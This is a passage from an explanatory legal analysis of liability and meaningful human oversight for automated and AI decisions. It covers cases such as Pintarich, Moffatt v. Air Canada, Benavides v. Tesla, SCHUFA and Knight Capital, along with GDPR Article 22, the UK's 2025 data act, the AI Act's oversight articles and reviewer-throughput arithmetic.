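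Machine autonomy weakens this route because a program is not an employee and cannot be careless. If a reviewer in the benefits office confirms a mistaken suspension, the claimant has to show that the reviewer was careless, and the reviewer may reply that any sensible official would have trusted the score. Wagner (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability*, expects defendants to argue that responsibility is diluted when a machine produced the recommendation. If the system suspends payments by itself, there may be no employee's mistake to prove. Wein thought owners should answer for automated systems simply because they own them, as Roman masters answered for the acts of their slaves.

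Under product liability, a claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. In the United States, a design can count as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This test works well for a simple product such as a ladder, but it is hard to say what the defect is when an AI program runs exactly as written but has learned something false from its data. Giuffrida lists many possible defendants, including developers, trainers, data collectors, device makers and users. Courts have also often treated software as a service, which puts it outside product liability. Although people make choices at every step of building an AI system, Tschider finds in *Humans Outside the Loop* that anyone harmed by an unsafe one has very few legal options.

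The European Union has rewritten its rules to deal with some of these problems. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and courts must consider a system's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. They can also order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if the company refuses.

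The directive also helps victims who cannot explain how an AI system harmed them. According to Htin, if technical complexity makes the causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts presume that it exists, and the company has to disprove it, for example with its logs. The victim still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

This will help someone hit by a delivery robot much more than someone refused a benefit. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not purely financial losses. A family that went without rent money because of a wrong fraud score would need another remedy, such as an appeal or a claim based on fault. The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

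### Decisions the law keeps for people

Liability rules apply after harm has occurred, but some laws limit in advance what a machine may decide. They set the limit close to the point where decisions begin to require value judgements.

Germany has had such a rule since 2017, in paragraph 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act. A public authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a specific legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation" (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026, *Germany*). An official has discretion when the law lets them choose between outcomes. A margin of appreciation gives the official, rather than a court, the final say on whether a vague legal condition applies. Without either, the law determines the result once the facts are known.

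Few decisions have qualified for automation so far. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration. Even a small amount of judgement can require a person. According to a Bundestag document, the aviation authority could not automate its fee notices because the regulations gave a range for each fee instead of a fixed amount, and choosing a figure within the range is an exercise of discretion.

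Whether an official has discretion is only a rough guide to whether a decision needs a value judgement. Applying a condition such as "prevailing public interest" requires a value judgement, but German courts can fully review how an official applies it, so it need not involve discretion in the legal sense. Some scholars do not want machines to apply such conditions either, though Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no support for this in the history of the provision. Conversely, automation may be lawful where an official formally has discretion but only one choice would be legal in practice.

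The consequence of breaking the rule also depends on whether the decision required discretion. An automated decision that only lacks a legal basis is unlawful but usually valid until somebody challenges it. If the decision required discretion, it may be void from the start.

A German benefits office would face a looser rule. Germany's social benefits code permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Suspected fraud seems a very good reason, so the office might automate routine payments but need a person for suspensions. German tax offices already sort cases in roughly this way. Software picks out unusual returns for officials to examine, and taxpayers can use a section of the form to ask for a person to look at their return.

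Bavaria went further in 2022 and dropped the bar on automating discretionary decisions from its law. Its authorities must instead check their algorithms regularly and give people an easy way to reach an official. This moved much of the protection from individual decisions to the system as a whole.

Paragraph 35a also leaves a large gap, because it applies only to full automation. German law places few restrictions on programs that recommend a decision for an official to approve. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that automation bias may then stop officials from using their discretion.

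### A decision that nobody made

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether a letter that looked like a decision counted as one if no official had made up their mind. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official could do so only on certain grounds, such as special circumstances that made it fair and reasonable, so the request called for a value judgement.

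The official handling the request typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The letter told Pintarich that the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this sum included interest. The official had not read the letter before it went out, and later testified that he had never decided anything about cancelling the interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016, the office cancelled a very small part of the interest and refused to cancel the rest.

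Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They accepted that the letter would naturally be read to mean that the payment would settle the whole debt, but held that the office had made no decision about the interest. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) summarises their test as requiring both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of it. In Pintarich's case, the letter was the objective manifestation, but no official had gone through the mental process. The judges admitted that this might seem unfair, and thought such mix-ups would be rare.

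Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that decisions usually involve a mental process, but thought this might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and the law on business names explicitly let computer programs make decisions that counted as the agency's own. Kerr would have asked whether the official was acting within the normal practices of the office, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He compared the case to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error, and signs it without checking, and who has still made a decision, even if it is not the one he intended.

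Kerr also worried that the majority's rule would let an agency escape a letter by showing that its official had something else in mind, so citizens could not rely on what it sent them. The bank had relied on the letter as well. Kerr doubted that such cases would stay rare as officials and software came to depend on each other. Australia's highest court, the High Court, refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018), so the majority's ruling stood.

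Kerr has the better argument about incentives, because under the majority's test an agency can more easily disown a letter if its official paid no attention to it. Still, the case does not make every automated decision void. The majority offered their test as a general description that might not suit every issue, and Parliament can pass laws that make a computer's output count as a decision. The computer in this case also only filled in a template, without judging anything, and an official failed to read the result.

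### "The machine did it"

Air Canada tried and failed to disown what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,640 and applied for the reduction. The airline refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after the journey.

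In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it had carelessly given them wrong information, and that they had reasonably relied on the information and lost money. Air Canada denied liability for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one page against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

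Air Canada lost the case over its chatbot, while the Australian tax office won the case over its letter, partly because the two claimants had to prove different things. Moffatt only had to show that the airline had been careless about what it told customers, not that anybody there had decided to offer a refund. Pintarich's case depended on whether an official had made a decision. His lawyers asked on appeal to argue also that the letter formed a contract, or that the office could not go back on a promise he had relied on, but the court refused because it was too late. He might have done better if he had made those arguments from the beginning.

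*Moffatt* was also an easy case to prove. A screenshot showed what the chatbot had told the customer, another page of the same website gave the correct policy, and an employee had already admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, so the tribunal did not have to find out how the chatbot worked. But someone challenging a credit score usually has no correct answer to compare it with. *Moffatt* is also a small-claims tribunal decision, which other courts do not have to follow.

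California adopted a similar idea in a statute, AB 316. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed the law in October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

The law does not make anyone liable without fault. A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that other people share the blame. A company can no longer win by arguing that the program acted alone, but it may win by arguing that no reasonable company would have expected the program to act that way. If the program is unpredictable enough, these two arguments are nearly the same.

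### Which person takes the blame?

Ruling out the machine does not settle which person should be held responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for one way this can go wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator may have had little control over what happened.

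Htin applies the idea to the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe. Uber settled with the family of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian who died. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. No criminal court examined Uber's decision to switch off the emergency braking.

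The driver deserved some of the blame, because her job was to watch the road and she could have braked in time if she had been looking. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly. Chesterman argues that a person in the driver's seat satisfies the "legal fiction" that the car has a driver, but that people who are not actively driving are unlikely to stay attentive enough to take over in an emergency. A court can fairly blame the driver for watching television and still ask why the company relied so heavily on her attention.

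In 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to decide whether Tesla shared responsibility for a fatal crash. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone, and as he reached down for it, the car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and struck a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had allowed people to use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had led drivers to trust it too much.

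The jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also ordered the company to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

Both drivers had looked away from the road while the car was partly driving itself. Procedure explains much of the difference in the results for the companies. Prosecutors in Arizona had to prove a crime, which is easier against one inattentive person than against a company where many people each made part of a decision. In Florida, the victims brought a civil claim, so the jury could divide responsibility by percentage and examine the system's design as well as the driver's behaviour. The victims also had good reason to pursue the company, because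 few individual drivers could pay $129 million. Uber settled in the Tempe case, so no jury divided responsibility in this way.

People who approve decisions at a desk can end up in a crumple zone too. Htin describes this happening to social workers who use predictive software in child welfare. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the program and a child comes to harm, but also blame them if they follow it and it turns out to discriminate.

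The legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta argues that a signature should not be enough to establish fault in such cases. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) gives the outline of the argument, which draws on Spanish and French law. A court should ask whether the person had a material capacity to control the process, and whether they used it. This capacity has four conditions:

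- access to the relevant information
- an understanding of how the system functions
- a real possibility of contradicting it
- effective power to intervene

A reviewer in the benefits office might see only a name and a fraud score, and have a manager who wants the queue empty by evening. The reviewer can formally intervene by clicking "reject", but has no information with which to dispute the score and no time to get any. On Silva Urdaneta's view, the reviewer's name on the suspension would not prove fault. A colleague who had the whole file, enough time and the authority to reject the flag, but approved it without reading the file, would find it much harder to deny fault.

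The Tempe driver is a harder case. She had a brake pedal, a clear duty to use it and a view of the road, so she seems to have had the capacity to intervene and failed to do so. But that capacity depended on an attention span that few people have. The four conditions do not settle how a court should treat control that someone has in principle but is unlikely to keep up for hours.

Silva Urdaneta adds two limits to the argument. First, a claimant still has to show that poor oversight caused the loss, which it did not if a careful reviewer would also have suspended the payment. Second, liability does not pass automatically to the deployer or the provider when the operator lacked control. The court has to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered. In the benefits office, that could be the manager who set the daily target, the official who chose the cut-off, or the supplier who would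 not explain the score.

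## When does the law count a person's involvement as meaningful?

A court applying Silva Urdaneta's conditions examines the reviewer's role after somebody has suffered a loss. Under data-protection law, the reviewer's involvement matters earlier, because some of the rules cover only decisions that a computer makes alone. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, a London local-government technology office, and the law firm Shoosmiths, says that in UK public bodies human review helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated" and may also be a legal requirement in its own right.

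Each reviewer in the benefits office has 200 flags to check a day. Suppose one of them confirms 196 based on the name and fraud score on the screen, and rarely opens the file.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Regulators treat this right as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

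The Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million in 2026 for unlawful automated decision-making, after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the system. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported that the authority's deputy chair said a person should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has appealed.

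A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by cancelling a contract or by refusing or suspending a benefit. Turning down an online credit application has a similarly significant effect, but recommending a film normally does not.

Under the exceptions in Article 22, an organisation may automate a significant decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The contract exception is narrow, because the organisation has to show that no less intrusive method would work. A benefits office has no contract with its claimants, and can hardly rely on consent from people who need the money for rent. It would need a law, such as the German social benefits code, and that law would have to protect claimants' rights. The GDPR's preamble lists fraud monitoring as one purpose such a law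 could allow.

Even if an exception applies, the office may not base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as a disability claimant's medical records, without either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These rights apply after the computer has decided, and are separate from the question of whether a person took part in the original decision.

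### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Under joint guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone simply click to approve automated decisions. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish authority (AEPD), takes its test from these guidelines. Oversight has to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far people are involved, and at what stage. The guidelines still treat a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies a computer's profiles to people without any actual influence on the result.

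The reviewer in the benefits office has the authority to reject a flag and may be competent. But a reviewer who sees only a name and a score has not considered the relevant data, so most of the day's 196 suspensions would count as solely automated. They would be unlawful unless a law authorised them.

A colleague who reads every file and also confirms 196 flags would pass, because the test concerns what the reviewer does, not how often they agree with the machine. In 2019, the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, considered both. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. It added that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system.

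### When the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice faced a different version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only an outline and treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had merely supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

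The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the reasoning. A low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could get around Article 22, and borrowers would lose protection. The agency that calculated the score would not have to explain it, and the bank would not be able to.

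Under the guidelines, an investigator looks at what the reviewer did, while under the SCHUFA ruling, the investigator looks at how strongly the outcome depends on the score. In the benefits office, 98% of this reviewer's flags end in suspension, which looks very much like "almost all cases". If an outside agency supplied the fraud scores, that agency would risk being treated as the decision-maker.

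But a high rate of agreement does not prove that people rely on the score. The colleague who reads every file may confirm 98% of flags because the files support them. The Court set no percentage, and it did not have to rule on a reviewer who investigates independently and usually reaches the same answer as the machine. The ruling also concerned a contract and two separate organisations. When one office both calculates the score and suspends the payment, it cannot leave the explanation to another organisation, so that part of the Court's reasoning is weaker, but the concern about circumvention applies just as much.

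### What explanation does a claimant get?

People have a right to an explanation of a decision that counts as automated. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), also known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was actually good.

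An Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by failing to explain the check properly, but the court enforcing that ruling did not know what the company had to hand over. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the Court of Justice answered that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in a way that is easy to understand. Sending a complicated formula does not meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

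Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports that, under the ruling, a company that wants to protect a trade secret can show it privately to a court or regulator. The court or regulator then weighs the company's interest against the person's.

A suspended claimant could therefore learn that the system had matched the claim with a wage record from March and would not have flagged it without that record. If the record belongs to someone else with the same name, the claimant knows what to dispute. In this respect, claimants may be better off if the law treats the decision as automated. An office that successfully argues that its reviewer made the decision may not owe this explanation, although administrative law may still require it to give reasons.

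### The United Kingdom's replacement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

Article 22A puts the regulators' test into law. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using a computer to evaluate someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. A fraud score is a form of profiling, so a reviewer who looks at little else is less likely to count as meaningfully involved.

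The consequences of failing the test have changed more than the test itself. The old article prohibited solely automated decisions unless an exception applied. Article 22B keeps strict conditions for decisions that use sensitive data. It also bars organisations from automating decisions on the legal ground that they serve one of the public-interest purposes Parliament has approved in advance. Otherwise, an organisation may automate a significant decision if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. These require it to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

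If the reviewer's involvement turns out to be a formality, an EU office has probably made a prohibited decision. A UK office that used no sensitive data was allowed to decide this way, but it broke the law if it did not provide the required safeguards. It may well not have provided them, since it believed its reviewers were making the decisions.

Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that certain arrangements do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to raise the standard or to approve quite superficial checks.

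The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. The benefits reviewer, who has that opportunity 200 times a day, would meet this test without opening any files. Parliament could have applied the same test to everyone, but it required actual involvement from other organisations.

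The ICO has drafted guidance on what that involvement consists of. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) states that a person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

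The person should do this for every decision, before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, because designers finish their work long before the system decides about any particular person. For the same reason, the managers who chose the benefits office's cut-off don't count as the humans involved in each suspension.

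Recruitment software provides a close parallel to the benefits office. In an investigation, most employers told the ICO that their software only supported decisions made by people. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who sees candidates marked red, amber or green, along with their answers. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button and could have read the answers.

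By that standard, the benefits reviewer is not meaningfully involved when they only glance at a flag. The ICO judges each decision separately, so some suspensions may still pass. If the reviewer reads ten files carefully and then clicks through the rest, only the first ten decisions have meaningful involvement. Since the office does not know in advance which decisions will pass, it would be wise to provide the safeguards for all of them.

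The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) sets similar standards for the person who reviews a suspension after the claimant complains. The reviewer must be able to change the result, and should consider the original data as well as anything new from the claimant. The office normally has a month to respond, or up to three if the case is complex, which is a long time for a family without rent money. The ICO also recommends tracking how often reviews change the result, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system.

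The ICO's guidance is not final. In November 2026, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### A demand for independence

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since proposed a stricter standard in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs enough time, and permission to act on that view.

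A reviewer who looks only at the score fails the committee's standard completely, but even a conscientious one might fail it, because independence is hard to achieve. Someone who already knows that a claimant scored 0.93 for fraud may read an ordinary gap in the records as suspicious. An office could ask reviewers to record a first opinion before they see the score, but that removes the main convenience of having a score.

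The committee's report is not law. It also recommends an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body, and the government can reject all of these.

### The duty to inquire

Public bodies in the UK have an older duty to inform themselves before making a decision, whether or not the decision counts as automated. In 1976, a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out a plan to replace them with comprehensives. He could do this only if the council was acting unreasonably, and the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock wrote that a court has to ask whether the minister asked himself the right question and took reasonable steps to find the information he needed to answer it.

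Lawyers now call this the *Tameside* duty, and it fits an official who signs what a machine recommends. A reviewer in the benefits office should ask whether the evidence against this claimant justifies stopping the money, not just whether the score is above the cut-off. Opening the file, which takes 15 minutes, would be an obvious step.

The office can reasonably reply that officials cannot investigate everything themselves. Ministers decide on the basis of summaries from civil servants, and a score is a kind of summary. Courts also usually intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. But the reply is stronger when the summary covers the important points. A reviewer cannot see from a fraud score that a tax record is six months out of date or that the claimant has explained it in a letter, so a court could well find that the reviewer failed to inquire.

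A successful claimant would usually get the suspension cancelled and the case decided again. The office might then read the file and suspend the payment again, this time lawfully.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists certain systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk. A system for granting or withdrawing benefits is one of these.

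Article 14 is mainly about the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out, and the measures should suit the system's risk and degree of autonomy.

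Under Article 26, the deployer, in this case the benefits office, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, report serious problems, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. When the system helps to make decisions about people, the office must tell them that it is using the system.

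Neither article puts a duty on the reviewer personally. If the software can display only a name and a score, the provider has probably failed, because nobody can interpret a bare number or tell when it is wrong. If the software shows the matching records and warns about old data, but a manager gives the reviewer 200 cases a day, the office is more likely to have failed.

Baum and Laux use their distinction between gates and switches to show how Article 14 of the AI Act differs from Article 22 of the GDPR. They call a gate's role constitutive, because no decision is made without it, and a switch's role corrective. Article 22 is naturally read as requiring a constitutive role, since a decision with a person in it is not solely automated. "Effective" oversight under Article 14 requires a corrective role, and the person must have the preparation and ability to perform it. A reviewer who clicks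 through 200 flags plays only a constitutive role.

Baum and Laux base this contrast on the wording of Article 22. The guidelines narrow it, because they also require authority, competence and attention to the data. But Article 22 still applies to one decision about one person, while Article 14 applies to the design of a whole system, so an office can satisfy either without the other:

- Suppose the system suspends payments at midnight unless a reviewer cancels the suspension. The reviewers have excellent training, clear information and plenty of authority, and they find most of the serious mistakes. This could be effective oversight under Article 14. The suspensions that nobody opened would still be solely automated under Article 22.
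- Suppose instead that reviewers read every file, but the provider has told them nothing about the software's weaknesses and given them no way to stop it. Their decisions are not solely automated, but the system does not meet Article 14.

One person can have both roles, but Baum and Laux warn that this creates a conflict. A reviewer who has to act before a decision can take effect is part of the process and may find it hard to judge it from outside. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer who looks for patterns across many decisions. In the benefits office, the overseer could notice that one reviewer confirms 98% of flags and find out why.

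The office does not have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as public benefits and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's demands are excessive and that the EU has only postponed them. Until the new dates, Article 22 remains the main EU rule on the reviewer's involvement.

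### What would a court need to see?

The reviewer's approval rate is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence on its own. A perfect reviewer would reject about four out of 200 flags, as this one does, if 2% of the flags were wrong, but about 40 if 20% were wrong. A court therefore needs an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong, ideally from experts who re-examine a random sample of flags without knowing what the reviewer decided. Successful appeals are a poorer guide, because many honest claimants never appeal.

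Even a large number of missed errors would not prove that the reviewer was rubber-stamping, since careful people make mistakes too. The court would also need to know what happened before each click. Computer logs can record whether the reviewer opened the file, for how long, and whether the score appeared first. A reviewer with 200 flags in a six-hour day has an average of 1 minute and 48 seconds for each, but a careful review takes 15 minutes. That figure alone would make it very hard for the office to argue that the reviewer had considered all the relevant data in every case.

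Written reasons that refer to the particular claimant help to show meaningful involvement. A note that the claimant's explanation does not account for wages in March is good evidence that somebody read the file, but the same sentence pasted into 196 cases suggests that nobody read them. Emails about daily targets, and the treatment of colleagues who rejected many flags, would show whether the reviewer had real authority to reject a flag.

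The GDPR requires an organisation to demonstrate that it complies, so missing records mostly hurt the organisation in a dispute over Article 22. Under *Tameside*, the claimant must show that the inquiry was inadequate, although a UK public body must be open with the court about how it reached its decision. A case under the AI Act would depend more on the provider's instructions and tests, the reviewers' training, and what managers did when the logs showed that almost nobody was opening the files.

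## How much does human intervention slow a system down?

A human check can slow a system by adding latency, the delay to a single decision, or by reducing throughput, the number of decisions the system completes in a given time. A doctor who takes a minute to answer each question adds little latency but can answer only 60 questions an hour, so a hospital that sends 600 an hour has a throughput problem. The benefits reviewer with 108 seconds for each flag also has a throughput problem, since no single claim needs an answer that quickly.

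### Is there time to step in?

A person on the loop can prevent a harm only by finishing the intervention before the harm occurs. They have to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the times add up:

t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act < t_harm

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) when it detects a blocked lane 150 metres ahead and sounds an alarm, leaving the driver five seconds to react. If the driver spends one second looking up from a phone, two working out what is wrong, one choosing between braking and changing lanes, and one moving a foot to the brake, the car reaches the obstacle just as braking starts. An emergency stop from that speed takes roughly another 65 metres, so the alarm would have to sound at least 215 metres away for the car to stop in time. These reaction times are invented, and a sleeping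 driver would need much longer.

In the Tempe crash, the software detected 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake. An alert at that point would probably have come too late for a safety driver who was looking at a screen. A driver who is already watching the road can sometimes react in time, having done most of the noticing and understanding in advance. But this requires constant attention, which the car was supposed to make unnecessary.

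Machines that trade shares leave people even less time for each decision. Liu and Xu write that autonomous systems operate faster than people can react, and Matthias listed processing speed as one reason people lose control of machines. The standard example is the American stockbroker Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 through a fault that lasted about 45 minutes.

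*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes how outdated code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. A technician had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. That code was supposed to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disabled the counter it relied on.

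Nobody could have approved those trades one by one, but 45 minutes is long enough to disconnect a server, so slow human reflexes explain only part of the loss. Knight's staff lost time at every stage. Its systems sent them 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, the first about an hour and a half ahead, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account but could not quickly tell where they came from, because the account mixed several sources and the monitoring screen lagged in heavy trading. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. When staff did act, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too.

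An automatic limit could have stopped the trading sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were building up, but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. The SEC also found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. A second technician could have done this days earlier, when a delay would have cost Knight almost nothing. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

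### Are there enough hours?

Throughput depends on working hours rather than reaction times. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for substantive review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the reviewer time that each one needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis, since nobody has fitted it to data from real institutions. The multiplication is hard to dispute. People can easily disagree about L, though, because a manager and a claimant may have very different ideas of a proper review.

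In the benefits office, V is 2,000 flags a day and L is a quarter of an hour, so the office needs 500 hours of review a day. Ten reviewers with six hours each provide 60. The office could:

- review 240 claims properly and leave 1,760 unreviewed
- give every claim 108 seconds
- employ 84 reviewers

It could also raise the cut-off until the system flags only 240 claims a day, but then its staffing budget would determine how much weight it gives to a wrongful suspension.

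A shortage of throughput creates latency. If the office properly reviews 240 claims a day and queues the rest, the backlog grows by 1,760 a day. After 20 working days it holds 35,200 claims, and a new claim at the back would wait about 147 working days.

Who the wait harms depends on whether payments continue during it. If they continue until a reviewer confirms the suspension, the public pays some dishonest claimants for another seven months. Honest families go without rent money for that long if the system suspends payments before the review. The delay does much less harm when the office only wants to recover an old overpayment and takes no money until the review is over.

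Hiring helps only for a while if the work keeps growing. Naito assumes that the review load grows by a fixed percentage each year, while an institution adds roughly the same number of reviewers each year. The load then overtakes capacity eventually, however much spare capacity there was at the start. Suppose the office employed 168 reviewers, twice as many as it needs, and then stopped hiring while its load grew by 30% a year. The load would reach capacity when 1.3^t = 2, which gives

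t = ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years

By the same calculation, permanently cutting the load by 95% would add 11.4 years. Slowing the growth is more effective, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

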